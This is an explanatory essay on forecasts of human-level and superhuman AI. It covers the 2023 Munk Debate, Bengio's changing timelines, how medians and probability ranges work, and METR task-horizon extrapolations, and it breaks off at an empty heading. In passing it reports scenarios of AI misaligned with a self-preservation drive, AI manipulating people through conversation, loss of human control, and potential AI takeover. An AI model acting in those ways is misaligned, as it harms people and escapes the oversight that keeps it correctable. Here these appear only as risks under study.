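# When human-level and superhuman AI might arrive, and what "foreseeable future" means in the debate

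## The 2023 Munk Debate and the terms used for dates

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about when machines will match people at intellectual work, and when, if ever, machines will surpass them. Some expect this within a few years, some expect it within decades, and others say only that it is far off. The timing matters outside the field because some of these researchers think that machines more capable than people could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. They call the chance of such an outcome existential risk. The phrases "five to twenty years" and "not in the foreseeable future" recur in the debate. The first gives a range of dates, but it is much harder to say what the second means.

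Both phrases appear in accounts of a public debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, part of the Canadian series Munk Debates. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The speakers for the motion were Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, a pioneer of deep learning, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI. The speakers against it were Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute. The debate was held at Roy Thomson Hall and sold out, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*.

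### The format and the vote

Each speaker had six minutes to open and then a short rebuttal. About forty minutes of open discussion followed, with the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, asking questions, and then the speakers made closing statements. The audience voted before the speeches and was supposed to vote again after them.

In the first vote, 67% supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said the debate might change their minds. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, the voting application failed in the hall during the second vote, and Griffiths asked for a show of hands, then told ticket holders to expect a ballot by email within a day. He called the debate a draw for the time being. Karl von Wendt, in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023), gave an early result of 61% to 39%, and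 a reader later posted a final tally of 64% to 36% under his article. The organiser's page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), gives a swing of three points and names the opponents of the motion as winners.

That swing is weak evidence of anything. Von Wendt notes that nobody knows how many people answered the email. Suppose 500 did, and suppose they were a random draw from the hall. The usual 95% margin of error would then be about four points either way, which is more than the whole swing. They were probably not a random draw either, since people who fill in a ballot the next day may differ from people who don't. (Von Wendt also tried counting the raised hands of the audience members visible behind the stage, and got something close to a tie.)

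Munk Debates (2023) repeated a news report that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but 3 points was the net change. The figure would be the same if 20% had moved one way and 17% the other. The audience also voted on whether there was a threat, not on when it might arise. LeCun opposed the motion mainly because he expects engineers to make advanced AI safe, and Mitchell mainly because she thinks such AI is a long way off. Someone who agreed with either of them could have voted against the motion, so the tally does not show when the audience expected such AI to arrive.

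### What the four speakers said about time

The words attributed to the speakers on stage come from written accounts that do not fully agree. Griffiths also interviewed all four speakers shortly before the debate, and The Hub, a Canadian online publication, published a transcript. The transcript is better evidence of how each speaker talked about dates at the time, but it cannot confirm what anyone said on stage.

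Bengio told Griffiths that he did not know when AI smarter than people would come. He said finding the missing ingredients might take "just a few years" or decades, and he wanted work on the danger to start now "whether it's three years or 30 years". Video Highlight's paraphrase of what appears to be his opening statement is similar, with machines as smart as humans arriving within a few years to a few decades. Two commentators who sided with Bengio and Tegmark attribute a narrower range to them. Von Wendt lists "5-20 years" for Bengio in a table comparing the speakers. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Munk AI debate* (2023), gives the same range for when both Bengio and Tegmark think superhuman AI might happen.

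Tegmark may not have offered that range at all. Von Wendt's table records only that he answered "yes" to whether AI of this kind is possible in the foreseeable future. In the interview, Tegmark gave no estimate of his own but said that many people expected superhuman intelligence in two years or even the next year. The closest match in the summary of the recording is an unnamed speaker's remark that superhuman AI could disempower people whether it came in five years, twenty, or even 300. If the range came from that remark, the speaker mentioned the numbers in passing to show that the date didn't matter to the argument, and commentators turned them into a forecast. Alternatively, Bengio may have stated the range explicitly in a part of the debate that the summary condenses.

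LeCun's position on dates is the most confusing of the four, mostly because other people kept stating it for him. Griffiths told Tegmark that LeCun saw human-level AI as outside any reasonable timeframe. Tegmark answered that LeCun had shortened his estimate a bit and should speak for himself. Bengio listed LeCun among the experts who think AI smarter than people could come in a few years. According to Byrnes, LeCun thinks human-level AI might arrive in five to twenty years, by some route other than large language models, the systems trained on huge amounts of text that run chatbots such as ChatGPT. In his own interview, LeCun gave no date for human-level AI. He said "not anytime soon" about machines that take over the world and replicate themselves, but a person can think that remote and still expect human-level AI fairly early. His only claim with a deadline was a bet that language models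 of the current design, which produce text one piece at a time, would disappear within five years, by June 2028.

Mitchell was asked about the distant future only indirectly. She told Griffiths that nobody could say what AI would be like 500 years from now. She did not expect that "in any near future" AI would become capable and autonomous enough to replace every aspect of what people do. Video Highlight paraphrases her as saying on stage that the extinction scenarios were unrealistic for the foreseeable future, and Byrnes paraphrases her as saying that dangerous AI will "absolutely not happen in the foreseeable future". Von Wendt uses "foreseeable future" in a question in his table and enters "no" as her answer. He writes elsewhere that in her view AI will be subhuman for a long time. *Munk Debate on AI*, a short commentary from 2025, quotes her directly on "unfounded speculations of emerging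 superintelligent AI". The quotation contains no reference to time, although the commentator takes her central view to be that superhuman AI is very far off.

Whether Mitchell herself used the words "foreseeable future" remains unconfirmed. She may well have, since a summary generated from the recording uses them to describe her opening, and Byrnes, working separately, uses them too. But people also use that phrase to condense someone else's vaguer statement. The wording matters somewhat because much of the criticism of her position targets those two words, though her reasons for thinking human-level AI is remote do not depend on them.

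Byrnes noted that Mitchell never put a number of years on the foreseeable future. He also pointed out that the motion, that AI research poses a threat, contains no date. The harm could come in ten years or a hundred under the motion, just as a giant meteor due in 2123 would count as a threat today. By his account, all four speakers and the moderator still argued vaguely about timing, as if the motion depended on it. He was hardest on his own side, especially Bengio. In one exchange that fits his complaint, according to the summary of the recording, a speaker for the motion asked LeCun and Mitchell how probable they thought it was that machines would replace people in most tasks within 20 years. Because the question had a time limit and called for a probability, it could have had a precise answer, but the summary records no precise answer.

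### Levels of AI

Part of the confusion is about which event is being dated. **Human-level AI** can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. **Superhuman AI**, also called superintelligence, is better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. **AGI** (artificial general intelligence) is a common name for human-level AI, but it has no agreed threshold, so two people can both predict AGI by 2035 and have quite different machines in mind.

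According to Byrnes's summary, Bengio and Tegmark on one side and LeCun on the other all say "5-20 years", but Bengio and Tegmark are dating superhuman AI, while LeCun is dating human-level AI, which presumably comes first. How much this difference matters depends on how long it would take to get from human-level to superhuman AI. It is nearly negligible if that takes a few months rather than decades.

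Definitions of the same level of AI also vary. Tegmark told Griffiths that superhuman AI is by definition better than people at *all* jobs and other economic activity. Read literally, this includes plumbing and nursing, so it requires capable robots as well as capable software, and a forecaster who adopts it should give a later date than one who considers only intellectual tasks. On stage, a speaker against the motion objected that people use words like "superintelligence" without a clear idea of what they mean. The objection applies to forecasts, because a date means little unless the forecaster has said what is supposed to happen by then.

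### Ways of stating a date

A forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive is usually called a **timeline**. Since nobody knows the year, the most informative timelines spread probability over many years. A reader who replied to Byrnes wrote this as $P(T < 20)$, the probability that $T$, the number of years until AGI arrives, is less than 20. A full timeline gives this probability for several different numbers of years.

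Here is an invented one, for human-level AI.

| By the end of | Chance that human-level AI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% |
| 2035 | 25% |
| 2045 | 50% |
| 2070 | 75% |
| 2100 | 85% |

The **median year** is the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event has happened, in this case 2045. Newspapers and surveys tend to report only this number. They leave out the forecaster's 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 and 25% chance by 2035. They also leave out the 25% chance that it has not arrived by 2070, and the 15% chance that it arrives after 2100 or never. A second forecaster might have the same median year but be nearly certain that the event will fall between 2043 and 2047. The two would give very different advice to a government deciding what to prepare for by 2030.

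Based on the same table, the first forecaster could also truthfully say that human-level AI will probably not arrive before 2040, which would sound sceptical in a debate, or that there is a serious chance of it arriving within ten years, which would sound alarmed.

(Why the median and not the average? If any probability at all rests on "never", there is no finite average year to report. The median still exists as long as the chance of arrival eventually reaches 50%.)

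A **probability range** is a span of years together with the chance that the event falls inside it. In the invented forecast, 2036 to 2070 is a 50% range. An 80% range that leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth would start after 2030 and run past 2100, and the table gives no end date for it. Because the width depends heavily on the percentage chosen, a range without a percentage is hard to interpret. "Five to twenty years", counted from the debate, means roughly 2028 to 2043. A speaker who says only that might be 50% or 95% sure, and the listener can't tell how the remaining probability divides between earlier, later and never.

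Probabilities are also sometimes given without a date. Von Wendt first listed 10% to 50% as Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. Bengio corrected this in the comments, writing that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop of researchers in reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by reward. Neither version, as reported there, includes a deadline, and a 10% chance of superhuman AI within five years is a far more startling claim than a 10% chance within a century.

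A **conditional forecast** holds only if a stated condition is met, such as "given that human-level AI arrives before 2100". Discarding the 15% of cases in which it does not arrive by then and rescaling the rest converts the table into a forecast of this kind. The chance of arrival by 2045 becomes $0.50 / 0.85$, or about 59%, and the median year moves from 2045 to about 2042 if the probability is spread evenly between the listed years.

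Three years is a small change, but the gap is larger for forecasters who are more doubtful that human-level AI will arrive this century. A sceptic might give it a 20% chance of arriving before 2100, with half of that 20% falling before 2060. The sceptic's median year is then 2060, on the condition that human-level AI arrives before 2100. Without that condition, there is no median year before 2100, because the sceptic sees an 80% chance that the century will end without human-level AI. Quoting 2060 without the condition would therefore badly misreport the sceptic's view.

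## The estimate of five to twenty years

Bengio put the range in writing in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, which he posted on his blog on 24 June 2023, two days after the Toronto debate. He gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman intelligence, so he meant the range as a forecast. Tegmark argued from how badly researchers had misjudged the progress of AI, and he attached no range to that argument.

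### Why Bengio changed his mind

Until 2023 Bengio thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He described how his view changed in a later post, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. The systems in his laboratory had been so incompetent compared with people that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, he first looked for its failures and found some incoherent answers, which suggested to him that it was still far from being able to reason. Within a month or two he was more impressed. To his complete surprise, ChatGPT had largely mastered language and, he thought, was close to passing the Turing test, in which a person chatting by text tries to tell whether a human or a machine is replying. When GPT-4, a stronger model, came out in March 2023, he saw clear progress on reasoning as well.

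He was also struck by how little the design seemed to have changed. He thought OpenAI had probably only used more computing power and trained for longer, or on more or better data. This was a guess, but it mattered a great deal to his estimate, because if scaling had produced the gains, more scaling might produce further gains without a new idea.

Bengio did not think scaling would be enough by itself. Using terms from psychology, he held that language models had much of System 1, which is fast intuition, and too little of System 2, which is slow, deliberate reasoning. In the interview published by The Hub, he told Griffiths that they were like impulsive machines that blurt out answers, mostly good and sometimes completely wrong, whereas people can examine a thought before they speak. In the FAQ, he listed what he thought was missing: reasoning, a model of the world, a grasp of cause and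 effect, and the ability to judge one's own uncertainty.

Experts who shared Bengio's general outlook disagreed about whether the necessary ingredients for human-level AI were already known. In July 2023 Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, believed they probably were, while he and LeCun believed that some were still missing. But Bengio had spent more than two years on a new way to train large networks that might supply the missing ingredients, and this work led him to think the field could be close to a breakthrough. A researcher in that position knows the problem well but may be too ready to believe that it is nearly solved.

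Bengio raised a version of this worry himself. One question in the FAQ compares research to climbing a mountain and finding a second mountain behind it. "Very true," he replied, and went on to say that his concern did not depend on scaling being sufficient. There might be a major obstacle that nobody could yet see, or there might not, and with billions of dollars going into AI it seemed wiser to prepare. That is a good reason not to rule out an early date. It does much less to support the other end of his range. To put the upper limit at 20 years with 95% confidence, he had to be nearly sure that no hidden obstacle would hold researchers up for longer, and his reply leaves that open. (Researchers have an old habit of placing human-level AI about twenty years ahead.)

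### How confident he was

Bengio gave three versions of the estimate in the summer of 2023, which differ in the event they predict and in how sure he was. The Senate version is in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023).

| Where | What he was dating | Range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAQ, 24 June 2023 | Superhuman AI, which "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks" | 5 to 20 years | 95% |
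| Senate testimony, 25 July 2023 | Human-level AI, "comparable to or stronger than humans on most cognitive tasks" | A few years to a couple of decades | None given |
| Later blog post, 2023 | Human-level AI | 5 to 20 years | 90% |

He gave the same range for human-level and superhuman AI, and he had a reason to expect little delay between them. Computers calculate exactly and can share what they have learned far faster than people can through speech, whose capacity he put at 39 bits per second. He therefore thought a machine built on the principles of human intelligence would soon be better than people at most intellectual tasks. His percentages are still slightly inconsistent. If the leftover probability divides equally between "earlier" and "later", he gave superhuman AI a 97.5% chance of arriving within 20 years and human-level AI only 95%, although human-level AI can hardly arrive second.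 He probably did not compare the two figures.

Bengio's wording elsewhere is less sure than either percentage. In the same FAQ, he wrote that superhuman AI could still be decades away and that he hoped it was, yet his interval leaves only about a 2.5% chance that it will take more than 20 years. The interval also gives about a 2.5% chance that it will arrive within five years. But he wrote of "a significant probability" that superhuman AI was just a few years away, and he told the Senate that arrival within five years was particularly worrying because scientists and regulators would probably need longer than that to prepare. Perhaps "a few years" meant six or seven, but it seems more likely that his uncertainty was wider than the interval he wrote down.

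His earlier forecast is another reason to suspect this. According to the FAQ, ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to change his range from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. The two ranges meet only at 20. He did not state a confidence level for the old range, but if it was also 95%, his estimate of the chance of superhuman AI within 20 years rose from about 2.5% to about 97.5% within months. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence surprises them, but one whose last range left out nearly all of the years he now considers likely has some reason to make the next one wider.

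### A worked example

Bengio gave a range and a percentage but did not specify how the probability is spread across the years. Working that out requires assuming a curve. A common choice for waiting times is the log-normal curve, on which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. It never gives a negative waiting time, and it treats errors as ratios, so arriving within half the median time is as likely as taking at least twice the median time.

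Take the 90% version first. If $T$ is the number of years from mid-2023 until human-level AI arrives, with a 5% chance that $T$ is under 5 and a 5% chance that it is over 20, the median is the geometric mean of the two ends:

$$\sqrt{5 \times 20} = 10 \text{ years}$$

The median is therefore mid-2033, and the window runs from mid-2028 to mid-2043. The standard deviation of $\ln T$ is $\ln 2 / 1.645 \approx 0.42$. For the 95% version, which concerns superhuman AI, the median is still ten years, but the divisor is 1.96, so the standard deviation is about 0.35.

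| Arrival by | Chance if 5–20 years is a 90% range | Chance if it is a 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Mid-2028 | 5% | 2.5% |
| Mid-2030 | 20% | 16% |
| Mid-2033 | 50% | 50% |
| Mid-2038 | 83% | 87% |
| Mid-2043 | 95% | 97.5% |

On either version, the probability of human-level AI before December 2026 is well under 1%. If that date passes without human-level AI, that would not refute this forecast as held in 2023. On the 90% version, the median would move about ten days later.

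The figures for the early years depend most on the choice of curve. Without a curve, we know from the 90% range with equal tails only that the chance of arrival before mid-2028 is 5%, and in principle nearly all of that 5% could fall before December 2026. The median also depends on the curve. Spreading the middle 90% evenly over the fifteen years would put the median at 12.5 years, near the end of 2035.

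If Bengio's old range of 20 to 100 years also had equal tails on a log-normal curve, his median estimate fell from about 45 years to ten.

### What other researchers told him

In the FAQ, Bengio also invited experts to estimate the risk in steps by giving probabilities for four statements, all of which assume no relevant change in regulation.

- **A:** within a decade, researchers will have worked out how to make superhuman AI cheaply enough for a midsize company to afford it.
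- **B:** if A is true, someone will deliberately give such an AI a goal whose achievement would be catastrophic.
- **C:** if A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance with a strong drive to preserve itself.
- **D:** if A happens and then B or C, existing defences will protect us.

The approximate risk of catastrophe is then

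$$P_A \times \bigl(1 - (1 - P_B)(1 - P_C)\bigr) \times (1 - P_D)$$

The date affects the risk only through $P_A$. Suppose B and C each have a probability of 50% and D has a probability of 80% (these numbers are invented). The risk is then 15% of $P_A$, or 1.5% if $P_A$ is 10% and 7.5% if $P_A$ is 50%. The formula treats B and C as independent, but they may well not be, since carelessness that allowed one would probably allow the other.

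Those two values of $P_A$ are the ends of the range that Bengio got for superhuman AI from his show of hands. In his correction to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, he added that most of the reinforcement-learning researchers who raised their hands had little or no exposure to AI safety, which makes it less likely that they had picked up short timelines from people who work on AI risk.

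Bengio may have been asking them about statement A. If so, the missing deadline would be ten years, because he wrote in the FAQ that answers from researchers he had consulted suggested the missing pieces would turn up within the next decade. Most of the workshop's participants would then have been more doubtful than he was. His own interval, on the log-normal curve, gives superhuman AI a 50% chance within ten years, which is the top of the range they gave him. The comparison is rough, because statement A is stricter than his interval about cost but requires only knowing how to build the system, not having built it. A show of hands in a workshop is also a poor way to measure a probability, because people can see how their colleagues vote.

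### Tegmark's argument from language

Tegmark told Griffiths that only three years earlier most AI researchers had thought machines were decades away from mastering language and passing the Turing test, and that they had all been wrong. He took this as a warning against being sure that superhuman AI was far off. Griffiths also said that LeCun had compared current AI to the brain of a rat, and Tegmark objected that rats cannot translate English into Chinese or turn a lullaby into a sonnet.

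If researchers were wrong by decades about language, their other estimates deserve less trust. But less trust should widen a forecast in both directions, so concluding that the remaining steps will also come early requires a further argument. One argument is that researchers were wrong about language because they underrated what scaling could do, and that they would underrate the next steps for the same reason. Bengio's account of GPT-4 supports this. But language may have been an unusually easy case for scaling, because the internet holds so much text to train on.

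LeCun disputed that researchers had been surprised. He told The Hub that the public was startled because companies release products all at once, while researchers had seen the important advances two or three years earlier and did not find the ideas particularly surprising. Bengio, however, wrote that ChatGPT's mastery of language was completely unexpected for him and many others. LeCun also said that Hinton had shortened his estimate a few months earlier, from 50 or 100 years to perhaps 20. So at least two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning had been surprised. This gives some support to Tegmark's claim about "most" researchers, though he offered no survey.

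### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Bengio has often spoken about dates since 2023, and his forecasts are easy to confuse because they concern different events. His estimate of one to three years in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (August 2023) was for when misuse of AI would directly threaten democracy and national security, not for when human-level AI would arrive.

Bengio's best-known later figure is "five to ten years", from an October 2025 Wall Street Journal interview. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reported it as the time until major risks from AI models could start to appear. Slashdot's summary of the same interview described it as the time until AI capable of posing such risks could arrive, and added that Bengio urged people to treat three years as the relevant timeframe. The three-year figure looks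 like advice on how fast to prepare, in case the danger comes early. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* appeared months later but relied on the October interview, so it does not contain a new estimate.

Five to ten years from October 2025 is late 2030 to late 2035. If AI able to pose major risks is roughly the same as the AI whose arrival he estimated in 2023, his view had hardly changed. The new range contains the old median of mid-2033, and about 46% of the probability on the 90% log-normal curve already fell inside it. He dropped the later years, but he gave no percentage with the new range, so we can't tell whether he had become more confident.

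In January 2026, Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026) reported that he now described a range of outcomes, from AI performing most human tasks within five years to progress slowing because the technology runs into limits nobody has yet seen. The headline mentions only the first of these. In the same month, Fortune (2026) reported that his optimism had risen "by a big margin", but he was talking about a technical solution to the safety problem, not the date.

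A month later, according to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), he said that the idea of AGI reaching human level had become meaningless, because AI systems would be extremely weak in some ways and still dangerous in the wrong hands. This is a problem for the 2023 estimate. If machines pass people at some tasks in 2027 and at others in 2045, "human-level AI" has no single arrival date, and two observers could disagree about whether the forecast had come true. The definition in his Senate testimony reduces the problem by requiring only "most cognitive tasks", but somebody still has to decide which tasks to count. The unevenness does not weaken his reasons for concern, because he had already argued in the FAQ that an AI could do great harm without surpassing people at everything, for example if it were good at manipulating them through conversation.

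Bengio has since described the pace of progress without giving a new range. In a speech in May 2026, he said that there was no sign of a slowdown in the data and that some measures, such as the complexity of the tasks AI can do, were growing exponentially (Bengio, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio accepts Testimonial Dinner Award 2026*). In September he told the news agency AFP that people like him had long expected the loss of control (The Straits Times, *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*).

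Tegmark has continued to describe what other people expect. In June 2025, in an interview reposted as Lifeboat Foundation's *Max Tegmark*, he said that we are much closer to working out how to build such machines than how to control them, but he gave no date for either. Kinas (2026), in *Insights from the Frontier*, quotes him as telling the historian Yuval Noah Harari in January 2026 that "most serious technical people I know have stopped talking about decades from now". Read as a forecast, this puts the upper end at perhaps twenty years. But it covers only people he knows and regards as serious, and because he has campaigned for a pause in AI development, he probably knows a disproportionate number of people with short timelines.

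### Whether the range is too wide to be useful

Critics often complain that "five to twenty years" commits the forecaster to very little. Fifteen years is a long window, and a government can't plan for human-level AI arriving in 2028 the same way it would for 2043.

With a confidence level attached, though, the range is inconsistent with the predictions of the people Tegmark mentioned who expected superhuman intelligence in a year or two, and of anyone who thinks it will probably take until 2060. It can also help governments plan. If a country had started work in mid-2023 on a law on superhuman AI, and needed ten years to write and enforce it, the log-normal curve gives a 50% chance that the machines would arrive before the law was working. The chance is 5% or less if the country needed five years, and above 80% if it needed fifteen. An official can act on those numbers without knowing the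 year. Bengio made the same point with pandemics, which governments prepare for although nobody can say when the next one will start.

The philosopher Toby Ord is more doubtful about early dates but draws a similar lesson. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he gave a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science, but said he could not rule out its arrival within nine months. He warned against using a wide range to justify picking the most convenient date. He argued that governments should hedge by protecting themselves against an early arrival while also starting on treaties and institutions that may take many years to build.

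The complaint is fairer when it concerns testing. A person who expects human-level AI in 2033 and a person who expects it in 2100 both predict that it will not exist in December 2026, so its absence then would tell us almost nothing about which of them is right. We can only begin to tell them apart this way in the 2030s. The curve gives a 50% chance that there will still be no human-level AI in mid-2033, and a 17% chance that there will still be none in mid-2038. Anyone who wants to check Bengio's estimate sooner has to look at whether AI systems are acquiring the deliberate reasoning he said they lacked, since that part of the estimate can change from year to year.

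## The case for superhuman AI within a few years

Some forecasters expect superhuman AI between 2027 and 2029, at the early end of Bengio's range or before it. They rely mostly on two measurements that change from month to month: the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and how fast AI companies improve their models now that the models do part of the research.

### Who expects it, and when

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gives some of the earliest dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) contains the group's forecasts for two events.

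- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers in the world working without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

TED-AI is close to superhuman AI in the ordinary sense. SAR is narrower, since a machine could qualify and still be a poor lawyer, but the group expects such a machine to build better machines quickly. All of its forecasters think SAR will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

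Kokotajlo's own forecasts are easy to misquote because he has moved his dates several times, both earlier and later, and has given dates for different events. One such event is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Some news articles from October 2026 repeat dates that he has since replaced.

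| When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, median somewhat later |
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | SAR | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely during 2027 |

The April 2025 entry comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of how superhuman AI might arrive. The group wrote the story around the most likely year, 2027, which many readers mistook for its median. The group's December 2025 model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model. The two Automated Coder medians are from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

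Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), gave three days of talks on the subject in November 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, with a potential takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months. Christiano also called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Without a probability, "potential" could mean a 5% risk or a 60% one.

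Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told The Wall Street Journal's magazine in October 2026 that AGI could arrive in two to three years. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he had said five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030, possibly sooner, in May 2026. In ten months, the earliest date in his range became about two years earlier and the latest about six years earlier. The article treats AGI as AI that matches human intelligence and gives no stricter definition from Hassabis. He has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the technology seriously, and he still lists abilities that current systems lack, such as learning continuously from experience.

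Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, reached a similar date much earlier. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. By AGI he meant roughly a machine that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. Kokotajlo and his colleagues therefore expect a more capable AI than the human-level one Hassabis and Legg forecast, and they expect it sooner.

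Some people who find the recent evidence alarming still doubt the 2027 date. One of them, thezvi, thinks the chance of SAR in 2027 is below 50%, though not far below. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody slowed down and nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had officially predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%, and the chance of such AI within ten years at above 50%.

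### Extrapolating the length of tasks

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI models. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. Models nearly always succeed at tasks that take a person a few seconds and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% **time horizon**. The horizon refers to human working time, so a model with a 16-hour horizon may finish a 16-hour task in one hour.

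METR's measure avoids a problem with ordinary tests, which is that models soon get nearly everything right and scores on a harder replacement aren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks. One contains 66 small pieces of software work that take a person one to thirty seconds. Another, RE-Bench, has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. The tasks are all rated by how long they take a person, so METR could plot GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same chart as models that write complex programs. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised version of the measure with more tasks.

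METR first found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth per year. For models released since 2024, *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth per year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives about four months.

If the doubling time stays constant at $D$ months, the wait for any longer horizon is

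$$\text{months needed} = D \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target horizon}}{\text{current horizon}}\right)$$

In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. A full-time month of work is about 167 hours, which is $\log_2(167/16) \approx 3.4$ doublings away, and a year of about 2,000 hours is 7 doublings away. Counting from May 2026 gives these dates:

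| Target | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 13.5 months: mid-2027 | 24 months: spring 2028 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 28 months: September 2028 | 49 months: mid-2030 |

On the faster trend, an AI model could complete half of a set of year-long software projects before the end of 2028. Such a model might be able to carry out long AI research projects too, which is why people who expect superhuman AI soon take the chart seriously.

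The starting point of the calculation is uncertain. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its current tasks are that long. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated about 40 hours for Mythos from its scores on other tests, but METR couldn't have confirmed that figure because its longest task takes 30 hours. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the newsletter writer foxphilip replies that policymakers should watch the slope of the curve and not worry about whether the true value today is 12 hours or 16.

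The arithmetic partly supports him. If the true horizon was 32 hours in May 2026 rather than 16, every date in the table comes one doubling earlier, which is four months in one column and seven in the other. Changing the doubling time from four months to seven delays the work-year horizon by 21 months. But the doubling time is estimated from the same measurements. If the newest models' horizons are too long to measure, nobody can use the chart to check whether horizons are still doubling every four months. One of the lines in *METR Time Horizons* has growth slowing to the old seven-month rate by the end of 2026, and METR's present tasks are poorly suited to ruling that out.

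A 50% success rate is also a low standard, since few employers would keep an engineer who failed at half their projects. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for that model but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The first is almost eleven times the second, a gap of 3.4 doublings. If that ratio held, models would reach a work-month at 80% reliability 14 to 24 months after they reached it at 50%, which on the faster trend means the second half of 2028. Even 80% is poor for unsupervised work, because a model with an 80% chance of success on each task would complete ten in a row only 11% of the time.

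Proponents usually reply that an unreliable worker is still very useful when its work is easy to check. Four independent attempts at a task with a 50% success rate produce at least one success 94% of the time, and an automatic test can identify it. This works for code that either runs or doesn't, but much less well for deciding which research question is worth a year of work, because nobody finds out quickly whether the answer was right. The reliability objection therefore pushes back the forecast dates for checkable work by a year or two, and leaves open what happens with other work.

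Most of METR's tasks have checkable results, so it is uncertain whether progress on longer tasks will lead to human-level AI. In May 2025 Second Thoughts argued that the original study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. Task horizons have since grown faster, which weakens the case against those forecasts, but the main objection still holds. A horizon of 2,000 hours on software tasks would not show that a model could run a hospital ward or negotiate a treaty.

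*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted data held back from the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Developers train these language models to work through a problem in steps before answering, which is much the kind of deliberate reasoning that Bengio thought was missing in 2023. If this one change of method caused the acceleration, the new pace may continue, but that explanation gives no reason to expect it to speed up again. Forecasters who expect further acceleration point to the effect of AI on research.

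### AI that speeds up AI research

Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. If each round of this feedback loop takes less time than the last, progress could be much faster than any trend fitted to past data. The British mathematician I. J. Good called this an **intelligence explosion** in 1965. The argument needs evidence that AI now adds a lot to research and that the feedback is strong enough to keep going.

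Anthropic divides its work into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing model training, and research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. It says Claude can work out for itself how to solve a vaguely specified engineering problem, and can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in judgement when choosing the goals. Anthropic also says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, though, because researchers may ask for more code when it is easy to get.

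#### METR's investigation at Anthropic

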